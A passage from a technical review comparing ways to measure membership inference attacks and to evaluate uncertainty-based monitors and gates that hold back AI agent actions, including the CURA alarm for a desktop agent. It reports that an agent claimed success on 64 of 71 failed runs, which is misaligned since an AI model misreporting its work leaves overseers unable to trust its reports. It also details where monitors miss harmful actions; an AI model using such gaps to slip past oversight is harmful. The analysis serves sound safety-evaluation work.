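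The attack by Yeom and colleagues is the loss threshold described above. Jayaraman and colleagues add noise to a record and measure how the loss changes, Shokri and colleagues train a classifier on the shadow models' outputs, and Song and Mittal set a separate threshold for each image class. The other four attacks, by Sablayrolles, Watson, Long, Ye and their colleagues, adjust for how hard each record is.

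The paper's own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), takes this last idea further. For each record, the attacker trains half of the shadow models with it and half without it. In each half, the attacker takes the probability p that each model gives to the right answer, converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a normal curve to the results. The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the target model's value. A record gets a high score only if that value is more typical of models trained with the record than of models trained without it, so an easy picture with a low loss in every model no longer scores high.

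| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | Detection at 0.1% | Detection at 0.001% | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | Detection at 0.1% | Detection at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Jayaraman | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
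| Sablayrolles | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 69.1% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Watson | 59.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 70.1% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Ye | 60.3% | – | – | 76.9% | – | – |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 82.6% | 27.6% | 11.2% |

The attack by Ye and colleagues has no figures for low false-alarm rates because, with 256 shadow models, it cannot be set to a rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. On WikiText-103, LiRA and three of the earlier attacks have almost the same balanced accuracy, between 65.4% and 65.7%. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, LiRA detects 0.09% of members, while the best earlier attack detects 0.02%.

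On CIFAR-10, the ranking reverses most clearly between Yeom's attack and Long's. Yeom's has much higher balanced accuracy, 59.4% to 53.5%, but at a 0.1% false-alarm rate it finds no members, while Long's finds 2.2% of them. This is because Long's attack is designed to pick out the 10% of pictures that least resemble any other. It makes no confident guess about the rest, so it can't do well on average.

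This comparison measures average performance by balanced accuracy and doesn't list an AUROC for each attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports AUROCs from a new run on CIFAR-10, where the attack with the better average score again detected fewer members at a low false-alarm rate. An attack that applies one threshold to all records had an AUROC of 0.600, against 0.556 for a version of LiRA that needs less computation because it uses only shadow models trained without the record. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the single-threshold attack detected 0.097% of members, no better than guessing, while this version of LiRA detected 3.3%.

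### What logarithmic axes bring out

On an ordinary ROC plot ten centimeters wide, the false-alarm rates up to 0.1% fit into a tenth of a millimeter. Carlini and colleagues therefore draw both axes on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same distance. If the horizontal axis runs from 0.001% to 100%, the rates up to 0.1% fill two-fifths of it. Random guessing is still a diagonal line, and a curve's height above that line now shows by what factor the attack beats guessing.

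The loss attack is no better than guessing at any false-alarm rate below 20%. This is clear when its ROC curve is plotted on logarithmic axes but easy to miss on linear axes, where the curve is above the diagonal over most of the plot.

Crossings between ROC curves also become visible. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked a language model after each of ten passes through its training data. AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.797, so by that measure the model leaked more as training continued. But at very low false-alarm rates, the attack detected fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

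These plots can also mislead. The area under the drawn curve is no longer the AUROC, and the left end looks as reliable as the rest even though it is based on very little data. With 25,000 non-members, the curve between false-positive rates of 0.001% and 0.01% depends on only the two highest-scoring non-members.

### For and against one fixed rate

A detection rate at one fixed false-alarm rate is easy to compare and doesn't require assuming how common members are, which an attacker often doesn't know. But Carlini and colleagues treat this number as an optional summary and ask researchers to always publish the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale.

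Which attack performs better can depend on the false-positive rate chosen. On CIFAR-10, Long's attack detects 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.7% for Sablayrolles's, but at 0.001% it detects 0.0%, compared with 0.1%. Privacy considerations give no reason to prefer either rate. Jiménez-López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage*, object that the choice of rate depends on the size of the test set, which makes results from different set-ups hard to compare.

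Detection rates at very low false-alarm rates also depend on very few non-members. With 25,000 non-members, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows 25 false alarms, while 0.001% allows a quarter of one, which in practice means none. The detection rate reported at 0.001% is therefore the share of members that score higher than every non-member in the test, so one unusual image can change it. In the runs by Jebreel and Sánchez, LiRA's detection rate varied between target models by about 5% of its value at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and by about 27% at 0.001%.

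The records an attack flags vary even more between runs than its score does. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole procedure 12 times, changing only the random seed. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. At 0.1%, the figures were 18,132 and 2,748. A score at a fixed false-positive rate can therefore be roughly right about how many members an attack exposes while giving little information about which ones.

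Setting the threshold in advance adds another source of error. Most evaluations choose it using the target model's own labelled records, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it using shadow models, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. The actual rate averaged 0.033% against models trained with stronger precautions against overfitting.

Small test sets make these problems worse. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) used 13 members and 103 non-members, so a single false alarm gave a false-positive rate of 0.97%. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) offers a partial remedy, a test of how likely an attack that picks records at random would be to find as many members with the same number of false alarms. If members and non-members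 are equally common, the five highest-scoring records will all be members by chance about 3% of the time. The test guards against mistaking chance for a successful attack, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

Partial AUC, which averages the detection rate over a range of false-alarm rates, is another option. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports it alongside the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and argues that partial AUC is more stable. That seems plausible, though partial AUC up to a 0.1% false-alarm rate still depends on the same 25 non-members.

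### What researchers report now

By 2026, measuring detection at a low, fixed false-alarm rate had become the norm. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes a recent consensus on detection at extremely low false-alarm rates, but papers agree less on which rate to use. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) favors rates such as 0.1%, *DIME* (2026) uses 1%, and *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses 5% and calls it stringent. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting 0.1% and 1% alongside AUROC, provided the test is large enough.

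Hayes and colleagues still use AUROC as their main metric because detection rates across a wide range of false-positive rates are hard to show compactly. They also plot ROC curves on logarithmic scales and report detection rates at several fixed false-positive rates.

Jebreel and colleagues object instead that the fixed rate ignores how rare members are. They want at least 95% of the records an attack flags as members to be members when 10% of the candidates are. LiRA's CIFAR-10 results at a 0.1% false-alarm rate imply a precision of 90% in that case, and 46% if only 1% of candidates are members. At a 0.001% rate, the precision would be above 95% in both cases, if the threshold actually kept the false-alarm rate that low. So there is a practical reason to insist on very low rates, even if the exact figure is a convention.

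### How far this carries over to a gate

The main reason for looking at the far left of the ROC curve also applies to a gate on agent actions. Harmful actions are rare, and a signal that reliably identifies a few of them is useful even if it fails on the rest. A gate that stopped one database deletion in ten and almost never interrupted safe work would be worth using.

LiRA's method may also carry over. Much of its gain comes from comparing each record with what is normal for that record. A gate could likewise compare an agent's uncertainty about a command with its usual uncertainty about commands of that kind, so that routine but complicated commands don't use up the false-alarm budget.

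Misses matter more for a gate than for a membership inference attack, however. An attacker who extracts training data can ignore the records on which the attack is unsure, and loses little by missing a member. When a gate misses a harmful action, the action goes through. LiRA's 8.4% detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate is a serious privacy leak, but on a day with 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, a gate with those rates would raise about ten false alarms, catch one or two harmful actions and let the other 18 or so through.

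A false alarm is also less serious for the gate's owner, because it leads only to a short review of an agent's action, whereas wrongly naming someone as a member discredits the attack. An owner with a 1% false-alarm budget has no reason to adopt the 0.1% budget used in the privacy literature.

In some uses of membership inference, missing a member is worse than raising a false alarm. A copyright owner screening a model for stolen works, for example, would rather check too many than miss one. For such uses, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of non-members an attack can correctly rule out while missing only 0.1% of members. Like Jiang's measure for mammograms, this fixes the detection rate instead of the false-alarm rate.

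On CIFAR-10 this reverses the ranking again. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, LiRA detected 1.38% of members, against 0.36% for a simple confidence threshold, but it cleared only 0.74% of non-members, against 17.1% for the threshold. On CIFAR-100 the confidence threshold did better on both measures, contrary to what the earlier comparison suggests. Chen and colleagues appear to have trained far fewer shadow models than the 256 used for LiRA's original results, which may be why LiRA did so much worse.

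## Confidence scores that decide whether an agent may act

A confidence score can decide whether an agent may act if the agent has to wait for a person whenever its score falls below a threshold. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) try out a score in this role in *Pinocchio*. Their scenario has an agent that sends emails, executes trades and modifies databases, and only its high-confidence outputs take effect without review. But the data are answers to benchmark questions, with wrong answers standing in for harmful actions and correct answers for safe ones, so they don't show whether the score would pick out a bad deletion.

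### Grading answers with a second model

Pinocchio is a separate language model that grades another model's answers. Its input is the question, the answer and, where known, the names of the benchmark and the answering model. The prompt then asks whether the answer is correct, with the options (i) no and (ii) yes. The grader computes a raw score for each option, z_i and z_ii, and the confidence is

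P(correct) = exp(z_ii) / (exp(z_i) + exp(z_ii)).

The uncertainty signal is one minus this value. Hayes and colleagues trained the grader on 32,419 answers that seven models gave to questions from 20 benchmarks. The grader needs a single pass per answer and no access to the answering model's internals, which companies rarely provide.

In the main test, on 1,953 answers to questions kept out of training, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863. The answering model's own stated confidence scored 0.610, answer length scored 0.566, and the two combined scored 0.649. A general-purpose language model acting as judge scored 0.532, little better than chance. On 700 hard questions answered by LLaMA-3.1-8B, five methods that sample several answers and compare them scored between 0.476 and 0.574, while Pinocchio scored 0.811.

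Some of the 0.863 AUROC comes from recognizing hard questions. When Hayes and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, it fell to 0.726. Leaving out the names of the benchmark and the model, which an operator may not have, lowers the overall figure to 0.813. They also tried to grade single steps of a model's reasoning and got 0.53, close to chance. This is a concern for a gate, which has to judge one action in the middle of a task.

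### Restating the gate's results

The paper reports the gate's coverage, the share of outputs that can take effect if at most 10% of them may be wrong. Coverage was 29% for GPT-5-mini, 35% for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Qwen3.5, and all the baselines had much lower coverage.

Coverage doesn't measure how many safe actions the gate stops, but other figures in the paper allow an estimate. They imply that GPT-5-mini got about 53% of its answers right. Out of 1,000 answers, the gate would release 293, about 264 of them correct and 29 wrong. It would stop 441 of the 470 wrong answers (a detection rate of 94%), but also 266 of the 530 correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 50%). The same calculation gives false-alarm rates of roughly 46% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Qwen3.5. If at most 5% of the released outputs may be wrong, the false-alarm rates rise to between 60% and 74%.

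A target for the accuracy of released outputs also stops being useful when harm is rare. If 0.2% of an agent's actions are harmful, a gate that stops nothing meets both the 10% and 5% error targets with full coverage.

For a gate with a 1% false-alarm budget, the relevant answers are those with the lowest confidence. The paper plots the whole ROC curve but has no table of detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates. It reports that 68 correct answers in the main test had a confidence below 0.1. With about 1,020 correct answers in total, a gate that stopped everything below 0.1 would have a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. A 1% budget allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold would have to be lower. The paper doesn't give the number of wrong answers below such a threshold, so the detection rate can't be computed.

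One table in the paper does allow the calculation, for a set of 1,930 answers meant to resemble financial analysis. It lists how many of the 1,087 errors a reviewer would find by checking the least confident answers first. The other answers the reviewer checks are false alarms, drawn from the 843 correct answers.

| Share of answers checked | Errors found | False alarms | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
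|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 193 | 0 | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 383 | 3 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 567 | 12 | 52% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 744 | 28 | 68% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 899 | 66 | 83% | 7.8% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the gate would detect about 45% of harmful actions, which would make it useful. On a day with 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, it would catch nine and raise about 100 false alarms.

But these figures are probably too good. The AUROC on the finance set is 0.952, well above the main test's 0.863. The finance set has 1,930 answers from nine benchmarks, and the main test has only 905 held-out answers from those benchmarks, so more than half of the set must come from elsewhere, most likely the training data. If scores in the main test followed normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.863 would correspond to 22% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection rate on new questions may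 well be closer to 22%.

### Scores with only a few values

Pinocchio's score can take any value between 0 and 1, so an operator can move the threshold until the false-alarm rate fits the budget. Many uncertainty signals don't allow this. A common one samples the agent's next tool call four times and measures agreement, the share of the four that match the most common call. Agreement can only be 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The strictest alarm fires only when all four calls differ, and if it still exceeds the budget, the operator can't lower the false-alarm rate further without turning the alarm off.

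Suppose that agreement is distributed as follows, in an invented example:

| Agreement | Safe actions | Harmful actions | False-alarm rate if the alarm fires at this level or below | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 8% | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 12% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 3/4 | 20% | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

An operator with a 1% false-alarm budget can't use this signal, even though its AUROC is a respectable 0.74. Its lowest nonzero false-alarm rate is 8%, or about 800 false alarms in a day of 10,000 actions, so the only threshold within the budget is the one that never raises an alarm.

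ROC plots hide the gap by joining the points with straight lines. The line from (0, 0) to (8%, 40%) passes through 5% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. To operate there, the gate would have to randomly flag one in eight of the actions with four different calls. On the day with 20 harmful actions, it would catch one on average. This is mathematically sound, but few operators would want chance to decide which of several equally suspicious commands goes to a reviewer.

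Partial AUC has the same problem, and its value depends on how it is calculated. In this example, joining the operating points with straight lines gives a mean detection rate of 24% up to a 10% false-alarm rate. Cai and Dodd's method, which counts ties against the signal, gives 8%. The difference comes from false-alarm rates below 8%, where only a randomized gate could operate, and from those between 8% and 10%. A study of a coarse score should therefore list the operating points that real thresholds produce, starting with the lowest false-alarm rate above zero.

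A better way to split the tied actions is to rank them by a continuous signal, such as the log-probability of the call (the log of the probability the model assigned to the text it produced). A perfect ranking would put all the harmful actions first, so detection would reach 40% before the first false alarm. Detection would stay at zero until the false-alarm rate reached 8% if the ranking were completely reversed. Random flagging falls between these extremes, so the second signal helps only if it can separate harmful from harmless actions within the tied group.

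More samples add levels to the score and make complete disagreement rarer among safe actions. But an agent may phrase a harmless search query differently every time, and exact matching would count each version as a disagreement. More samples also don't help detect errors that the model repeats. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question on which all the sampled answers are the same wrong result, so uncertainty measured by agreement stays low. In the invented example, a quarter of harmful actions have full agreement, and catching them requires raising an alarm on every action. When Hayes and colleagues raised the number of samples from 10 to 40 for one such method, its AUROC stayed at about 0.48.

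### Agreement signals in two tests

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) shows how little data the AUROC of a coarse signal can depend on. A language model answered 60 arithmetic word problems and got four wrong. For each answer, Sethi sampled three more and measured the share that matched the original. That share was 1 for 58 of the 60 answers, and the AUROC was 0.750. Rewording the prompt three times gave the same agreement values on all 60 answers, and so the same AUROC.

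An AUROC of 0.750 results when the two answers with lower agreement are both errors. They outscore all 56 correct answers, and the other two errors tie with all of them, which gives (2 × 1 + 2 × ½)/4. As an operating point, this is better than the AUROC suggests, because half of the errors set off the alarm and no correct answer does. The next available threshold would stop every answer. A coarse signal can reach a low false-alarm rate if very few safe cases share its highest value. But detecting two of four errors is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between 7% and 93%, and no false alarms among 56 correct answers is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

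The order of tied cases can also change a result. In another run, Sethi kept the 30 most confident of 50 answers, and all 30 were correct. But the cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers, which the file happened to list in a favorable order. With a different order, accuracy could have been as low as 96.7%. Any program that sorts cases by score and cuts the list at a 1% false-alarm rate can have the same problem.

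Sethi also reports a case where excellent detection brought no benefit. In a simulated household, a signal based on rewording the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.990 at telling successful runs from failed ones. The controller used this signal to replace doubtful actions with new samples, but the agent succeeded on exactly the same 11 of 30 tasks as it did without the controller. A gate that sends actions to a person should do better than resampling from the same model, but its detection rate is still an upper limit on the share of harm it prevents, since the reviewer may approve a bad command.

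*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compares four ways to detect tool errors, using 3,836 steps from three open models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The four are agreement among four sampled tool calls, the entropy of the call's text (how spread out the model's choices were at each word), the text's log-probability, and a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. On ordinary tasks, agreement had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.70, and entropy between 0.72 and 0.80. When an attack tried to override the system's instructions, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.431 on one model, worse than chance, while entropy's stayed at 0.758.

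The only other measure in the comparison is average precision, the mean precision as the threshold falls. It depends on how common errors are, and they must have been very common here, because the probe that did worse than chance still had an average precision of 0.573. Neither measure shows how many errors a gate would catch within a false-alarm budget. For agreement, much of the question could be settled by reporting the share of each model's correct steps on which all four calls differed. If that share is above 1%, no fixed threshold on agreement alone can meet a 1% budget. The labels also limit the comparison, because a call counts as an error whenever it doesn't match the benchmark's reference, even if it would do no harm.

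When an agent states its confidence also matters. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents give a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long web-research tasks. At the last step, the average AUROC for predicting a wrong final answer was 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested averaged more than 0.60. They attribute this partly to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which makes earlier doubts irrelevant. A gate in the middle of a task therefore can't rely on an AUROC measured at the end, although a signal that predicts the final answer poorly might still predict the immediate effect of one command.

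### Uncertainty about predicted consequences

The most direct signal of a harmful misprediction is the prediction's uncertainty. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow an action, and some also estimate how far off the prediction may be. Published tests of these estimates at a fixed false-alarm rate seem to exist only for robots.

The most informative study is *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which trained a world model on successful demonstrations of four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle. Two of the tasks were in simulation and two were on a real robot. The model uses recent camera images and the next four commands to predict what the camera will show four steps later. The test covers 320 failed and 80 successful runs, and a successful run counts as a false alarm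 if the score crosses the threshold at any moment.

Huang and colleagues derived different scores from the same model. One draws 16 predictions and measures how much they vary, which is possible before the robot moves. Another waits for the outcome and measures its distance from a single prediction. Their own method also waits, then measures how well the outcome fits the whole range of outcomes that the model considers normal. With a 5% false-alarm budget for each task, the scores detected these shares of failures:

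| Score | Available before acting | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation among predictions | Yes | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| Distance from one prediction | No | 29.1% | 31.2% |
| Fit with normal outcomes | No | 96.9% | 48.8% |

A score with no information would detect about 5%, so the world model's uncertainty about what would follow the robot's actions was almost useless as a warning. Two signals from the robot's controller, which measure disagreement among the movements the robot might make next, did better, detecting 54.1% and 34.4%.

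These figures use thresholds taken from the test runs themselves. Huang and colleagues also set thresholds in advance, at the highest score in 19 other successful runs of each task. With the wrist camera, the fit score then detected 95.6% of failures with false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs, and the variation among predictions detected 4.1% of failures with no false alarms. The 2.5% is two runs out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%.

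The test may be unusually hard for a signal that comes before the action. The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by pulling the tissue away or making the needle slip, and there is no reason to expect high uncertainty in a forecast made before such a disturbance. When a coding agent follows a junction into live files, the junction exists before the agent acts, so a good world model could in principle show uncertainty about where it leads. Low uncertainty on surgical failures is therefore weak evidence about commands whose danger exists beforehand.

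An earlier robot study had the opposite result. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a world model's uncertainty to monitor a two-armed robot plugging in cables. With a threshold meant to allow 15% false alarms, this method detected 95.1% of failures and raised false alarms on about 12% of normal runs. Uncertainty did better than prediction error, which detected 87.5% of failures.

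Several differences between the studies could explain this. The 15% budget is three times as large as Huang and colleagues', and Ward and colleagues trained their model to output its uncertainty directly, while Huang and colleagues measured the spread of samples. The main failure was a dropped cable, and the score often rose before the drop, while the robot was still fumbling. The test included only seven normal and nine failed runs. The threshold was set on seven other normal runs, which are too few to support a budget below 12.5% under Huang and colleagues' rule. The result is encouraging for using uncertainty as a warning, but it doesn't show how well this would work at a 1% budget.

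Other work on robots and simulated environments leaves out part of what a gate's operator needs. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) detects wrong predictions before the true outcome is known. It reports AUROC (0.80 in one simulated environment and 0.69 in another) and the area under the precision-recall curve, but no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. *LM-X* (2026) sets its alarm to give 10% false alarms and measures how early it fires, which was on average 1.54 seconds before a failure in the better version.

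For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is *MLE-World* (2026), in which a language model predicts what a machine-learning program will output without running it. The model assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as a clean run or a particular type of error, and its uncertainty is the total probability of all outcomes except the most likely one. A similar model could forecast the effects of a deletion, though losing a database is much more serious than crashing an experiment.

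Any such score would also need testing on the actions an agent chooses. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers usually measure uncertainty on data similar to the training data, while a planner seeks out situations that its model predicts will go well. Some of those predictions are favorable only because the model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that if the model is overconfident in those cases, the planner can rank a plan as reliable when its consequences are not. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms and good detection on recorded actions could then miss many more of the harmful actions that the planner selects.

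## A computer-use agent's alarm at three false-alarm budgets

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) builds an alarm for a desktop agent and measures its detection rate at false-alarm budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%. The agent works on an Ubuntu computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of office, browser and system tasks graded by a program. One language model, qwen3.7-plus, checks whether each task is feasible, plans it and carries it out in up to 100 steps. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. The other 71, including those with partly correct results, count as failures.

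Kumar and colleagues count alarms per run, so a single alarm at any point flags the whole run. Failure is broader than harmful misprediction, since an agent can fail a task without damaging anything.

The agent's own reports would have revealed none of these failures. It ended 64 of the 71 failed runs by claiming success. Six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model, although in one failed run it wrote in its reasoning that it should declare the task infeasible. A smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same 361 tasks, so how much an operator learns from such reports depends heavily on the model.

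### Six signals and a running sum

CURA, the monitor, is a separate program that reads the agent's logs and screenshots and makes no language-model calls. After each step it updates six numbers. The first two are the count of output tokens and the share of the last ten steps in which the agent's reasoning matched one of sixteen phrase patterns, such as "not working" or "different approach". The third compares the step's duration, token count, reasoning length and amount of screen change with those of the same kind of action in successful runs. The other three are computed from the screenshots and measure how the agent's visits are spread over the screens it has seen, how new the recent screens are, and how surprising the next screen is.

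To compute the surprise, an image encoder turns each screenshot into a list of 768 numbers, e. A linear model, fitted only on successful runs, predicts the next list, ê, from the current one and a few facts about the step. The surprise is

r = 1 − cos(ê, e),

which is zero when the predicted and actual lists point in the same direction. Of the six signals this comes closest to detecting a misprediction, but the linear model doesn't take the agent's action as input. It measures whether the screen changed as it usually does in successful runs, and not whether the agent's own forecast came true.

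CURA puts the six signals on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, with signs set so that higher means riskier. Their sum at step t is S_t. A single high value means little, so the alarm works on a running sum:

W_0 = 0, W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5).

The alarm fires when W reaches a threshold. E. S. Page devised this kind of running sum, known as CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control in manufacturing, where a small lasting shift matters more than one odd item. Subtracting 0.5 lowers the sum when nothing unusual is happening. The floor at zero prevents a smooth start from pushing the sum so low that it would hide later trouble.

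The thresholds for the three budgets were 42.70, 16.97 and 5.47. An invented run shows how the sum approaches them:

| Step | S | W | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | |
| 3 | −2.0 | 0 | |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | |
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 20% budget |
| 6 | −0.5 | 5.5 | |
| 7 | 5.0 | 10.0 | |
| 8 | 4.5 | 14.0 | |
| 9 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 10% budget |

If S stayed at 4.0, the alarm for the 5% budget would fire at step 17. An S of 4.0 is not extreme, since six signals averaging two-thirds of a standard deviation above normal are enough to produce it. To set off the 10% alarm in a single step from zero, the six signals would have to average almost three standard deviations above normal. The sum is therefore suited to detecting an agent that struggles for a while. It would rarely catch a single bad deletion, and even then the alarm would come after the command had run.

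### Certifying the threshold on successful runs

Choosing the threshold takes no failed runs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, devised the method, which can cap many kinds of error rate for any trained model. Applied to an alarm with false-alarm budget α, it has three steps:

1. List candidate thresholds from highest to lowest before looking at the calibration runs, a set of n successful runs kept for this purpose.
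2. At the highest threshold, count the false alarms, x, and compute the probability of seeing x or fewer if the true false-alarm rate were exactly α. This is the binomial tail p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ x).
3. If p is at most 5%, accept the threshold and test the next one down. At the first threshold that fails, stop and use the last one accepted.

With 290 successful runs and a 10% budget, a threshold with 20 false alarms passes (p is about 4%), but one with 21 fails (p is about 7%). The maximum is 8 false alarms for a 5% budget and 46 for a 20% budget. A certified alarm therefore leaves part of its budget unused. Even with no false alarms, 290 runs are slightly too few to certify a 1% budget.

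Testing many thresholds normally requires a stricter cutoff for each test, since every test is another chance to accept a bad threshold by luck. The fixed order makes this unnecessary because the procedure must accept each threshold before moving to the next. It can choose a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds the budget only if it accepts the first such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. So with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration runs, the chosen threshold keeps the true false-alarm rate within the budget.

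The certificate covers only the false-alarm rate. An alarm driven by random numbers could qualify for it while firing no more often on failed runs than on successful ones. The certificate also applies to the average over all successful runs, not to each kind of task. At the 10% budget, CURA's alarm fired on 7 of 65 successful runs that involved several applications and on none of 41 that involved image editing or the operating system. Finally, the certificate holds only while new successful runs resemble the calibration runs.

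CURA's main thresholds produced 7, 19 and 46 false alarms among the 290 successful runs, close to the maximum the exact test allows for 290 runs. Kumar and colleagues describe separate runs for fitting and calibration, but these counts suggest that all 290 helped set the main thresholds. Their second test provides better evidence. They divided the successful runs into three parts 200 times, fitting the monitor on one part, choosing the threshold on another and counting false alarms on the third. The measured false-alarm rates averaged 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0%, and they exceeded their budgets in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the repeats. The last figure is slightly above 5%, but the measured rate on a small test set can exceed the budget by chance even when the true rate doesn't.

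The alarm catches fewer failures when its threshold is certified. At the certified 10% threshold, it caught 30 of the 71 failures. It caught 35 at a threshold set so that exactly 10% of the recorded successful runs gave false alarms, but that threshold comes with no assurance about future runs.

A budget per run is much stricter than the same budget per action. The successful runs contained roughly 4,300 actions, so 19 false alarms is about one in 230 actions, or 0.4%. On OSWorld, where a fifth of the runs failed, 30 of the 49 alarms concerned failures, a precision of 61%. If only 0.2% of runs were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 1.3%.

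### AUROC and detection side by side

Failed runs tend to be long. *CURA*'s failed runs averaged 2.4 times as many steps as its successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs by three coding agents were 20 to 49 steps longer than successful ones on one benchmark and 22 to 74 steps longer on another. Counting steps can therefore catch some failures, and a monitor with a visual encoder and six signals should do better than that. Kumar and colleagues compared the monitor with two simpler alarms, both certified in the same way. One keeps a running sum of token use alone, and the other fires when a run reaches a certain number of steps.

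| Signal | AUROC on finished runs | Detection at 5% budget | Detection at 10% budget | Detection at 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURA | 0.828 | 24% | 41% | 56% |
| Tokens | 0.802 | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| Steps | 0.702 | 18% | 34% | 47% |

At the 20% budget, CURA detects about 50% more failures than the token alarm, but its AUROC is only 0.026 higher, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.101). Someone who saw only the AUROCs might reasonably drop the monitor and count tokens. Token counting also leads step counting by 0.10 in AUROC, but the two alarms detect equally many failures at the 10% budget, and the step alarm detects six more at 20%.

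But only the step count uses the same score in both columns. The AUROC of 0.828 is for a weighted combination of eight signals computed over the finished run, with weights learned from runs labeled as failed or successful. The detection rates are for the running sum, which adds six signals with equal weight and uses no failure labels. The token AUROC is for the total at the end of the run, while the token alarm accumulates unusually high token use step by step. So the contrast between CURA and tokens comes partly from the change in measure and partly from the change in the scores being measured.

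This also leaves out an alarm based on the total number of tokens. That total only rises during a run, so an operator could set a limit on it just as on the number of steps. The alarm would rank runs exactly as they were ranked for the 0.802. Kumar and colleagues don't report its detection rates, which might be better than those of the running sum of tokens.

The AUROC of 0.828 is somewhat inflated, because Kumar and colleagues fitted the models of normal behavior on all 290 successful runs and then scored those same runs. When they left the scored runs out of both the fitting and the choice of signals, AUROC fell to 0.802, the same as counting tokens. In the original fit, surprise at the next screen was the only added signal that raised AUROC significantly, from 0.803 to 0.828 (p = 0.043).

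### How firm the lead is

With 71 failures, each one is worth 1.4 percentage points. At the 10% budget, the gap between 41% and 34% is five failed runs, and at the 5% budget the token alarm is ahead by about two. The comparison is also uneven, because CURA's rates are averages over the 200 repeats with separate test runs, while each simple alarm's threshold comes from the same successful runs that measure its false alarms. On equal terms, with all thresholds set and measured on the same runs, the counts are:

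| Alarm | Failures detected at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURA | 20 | 30 | 43 |
| Tokens | 19 | 24 | 27 |
| Steps | 13 | 24 | 33 |

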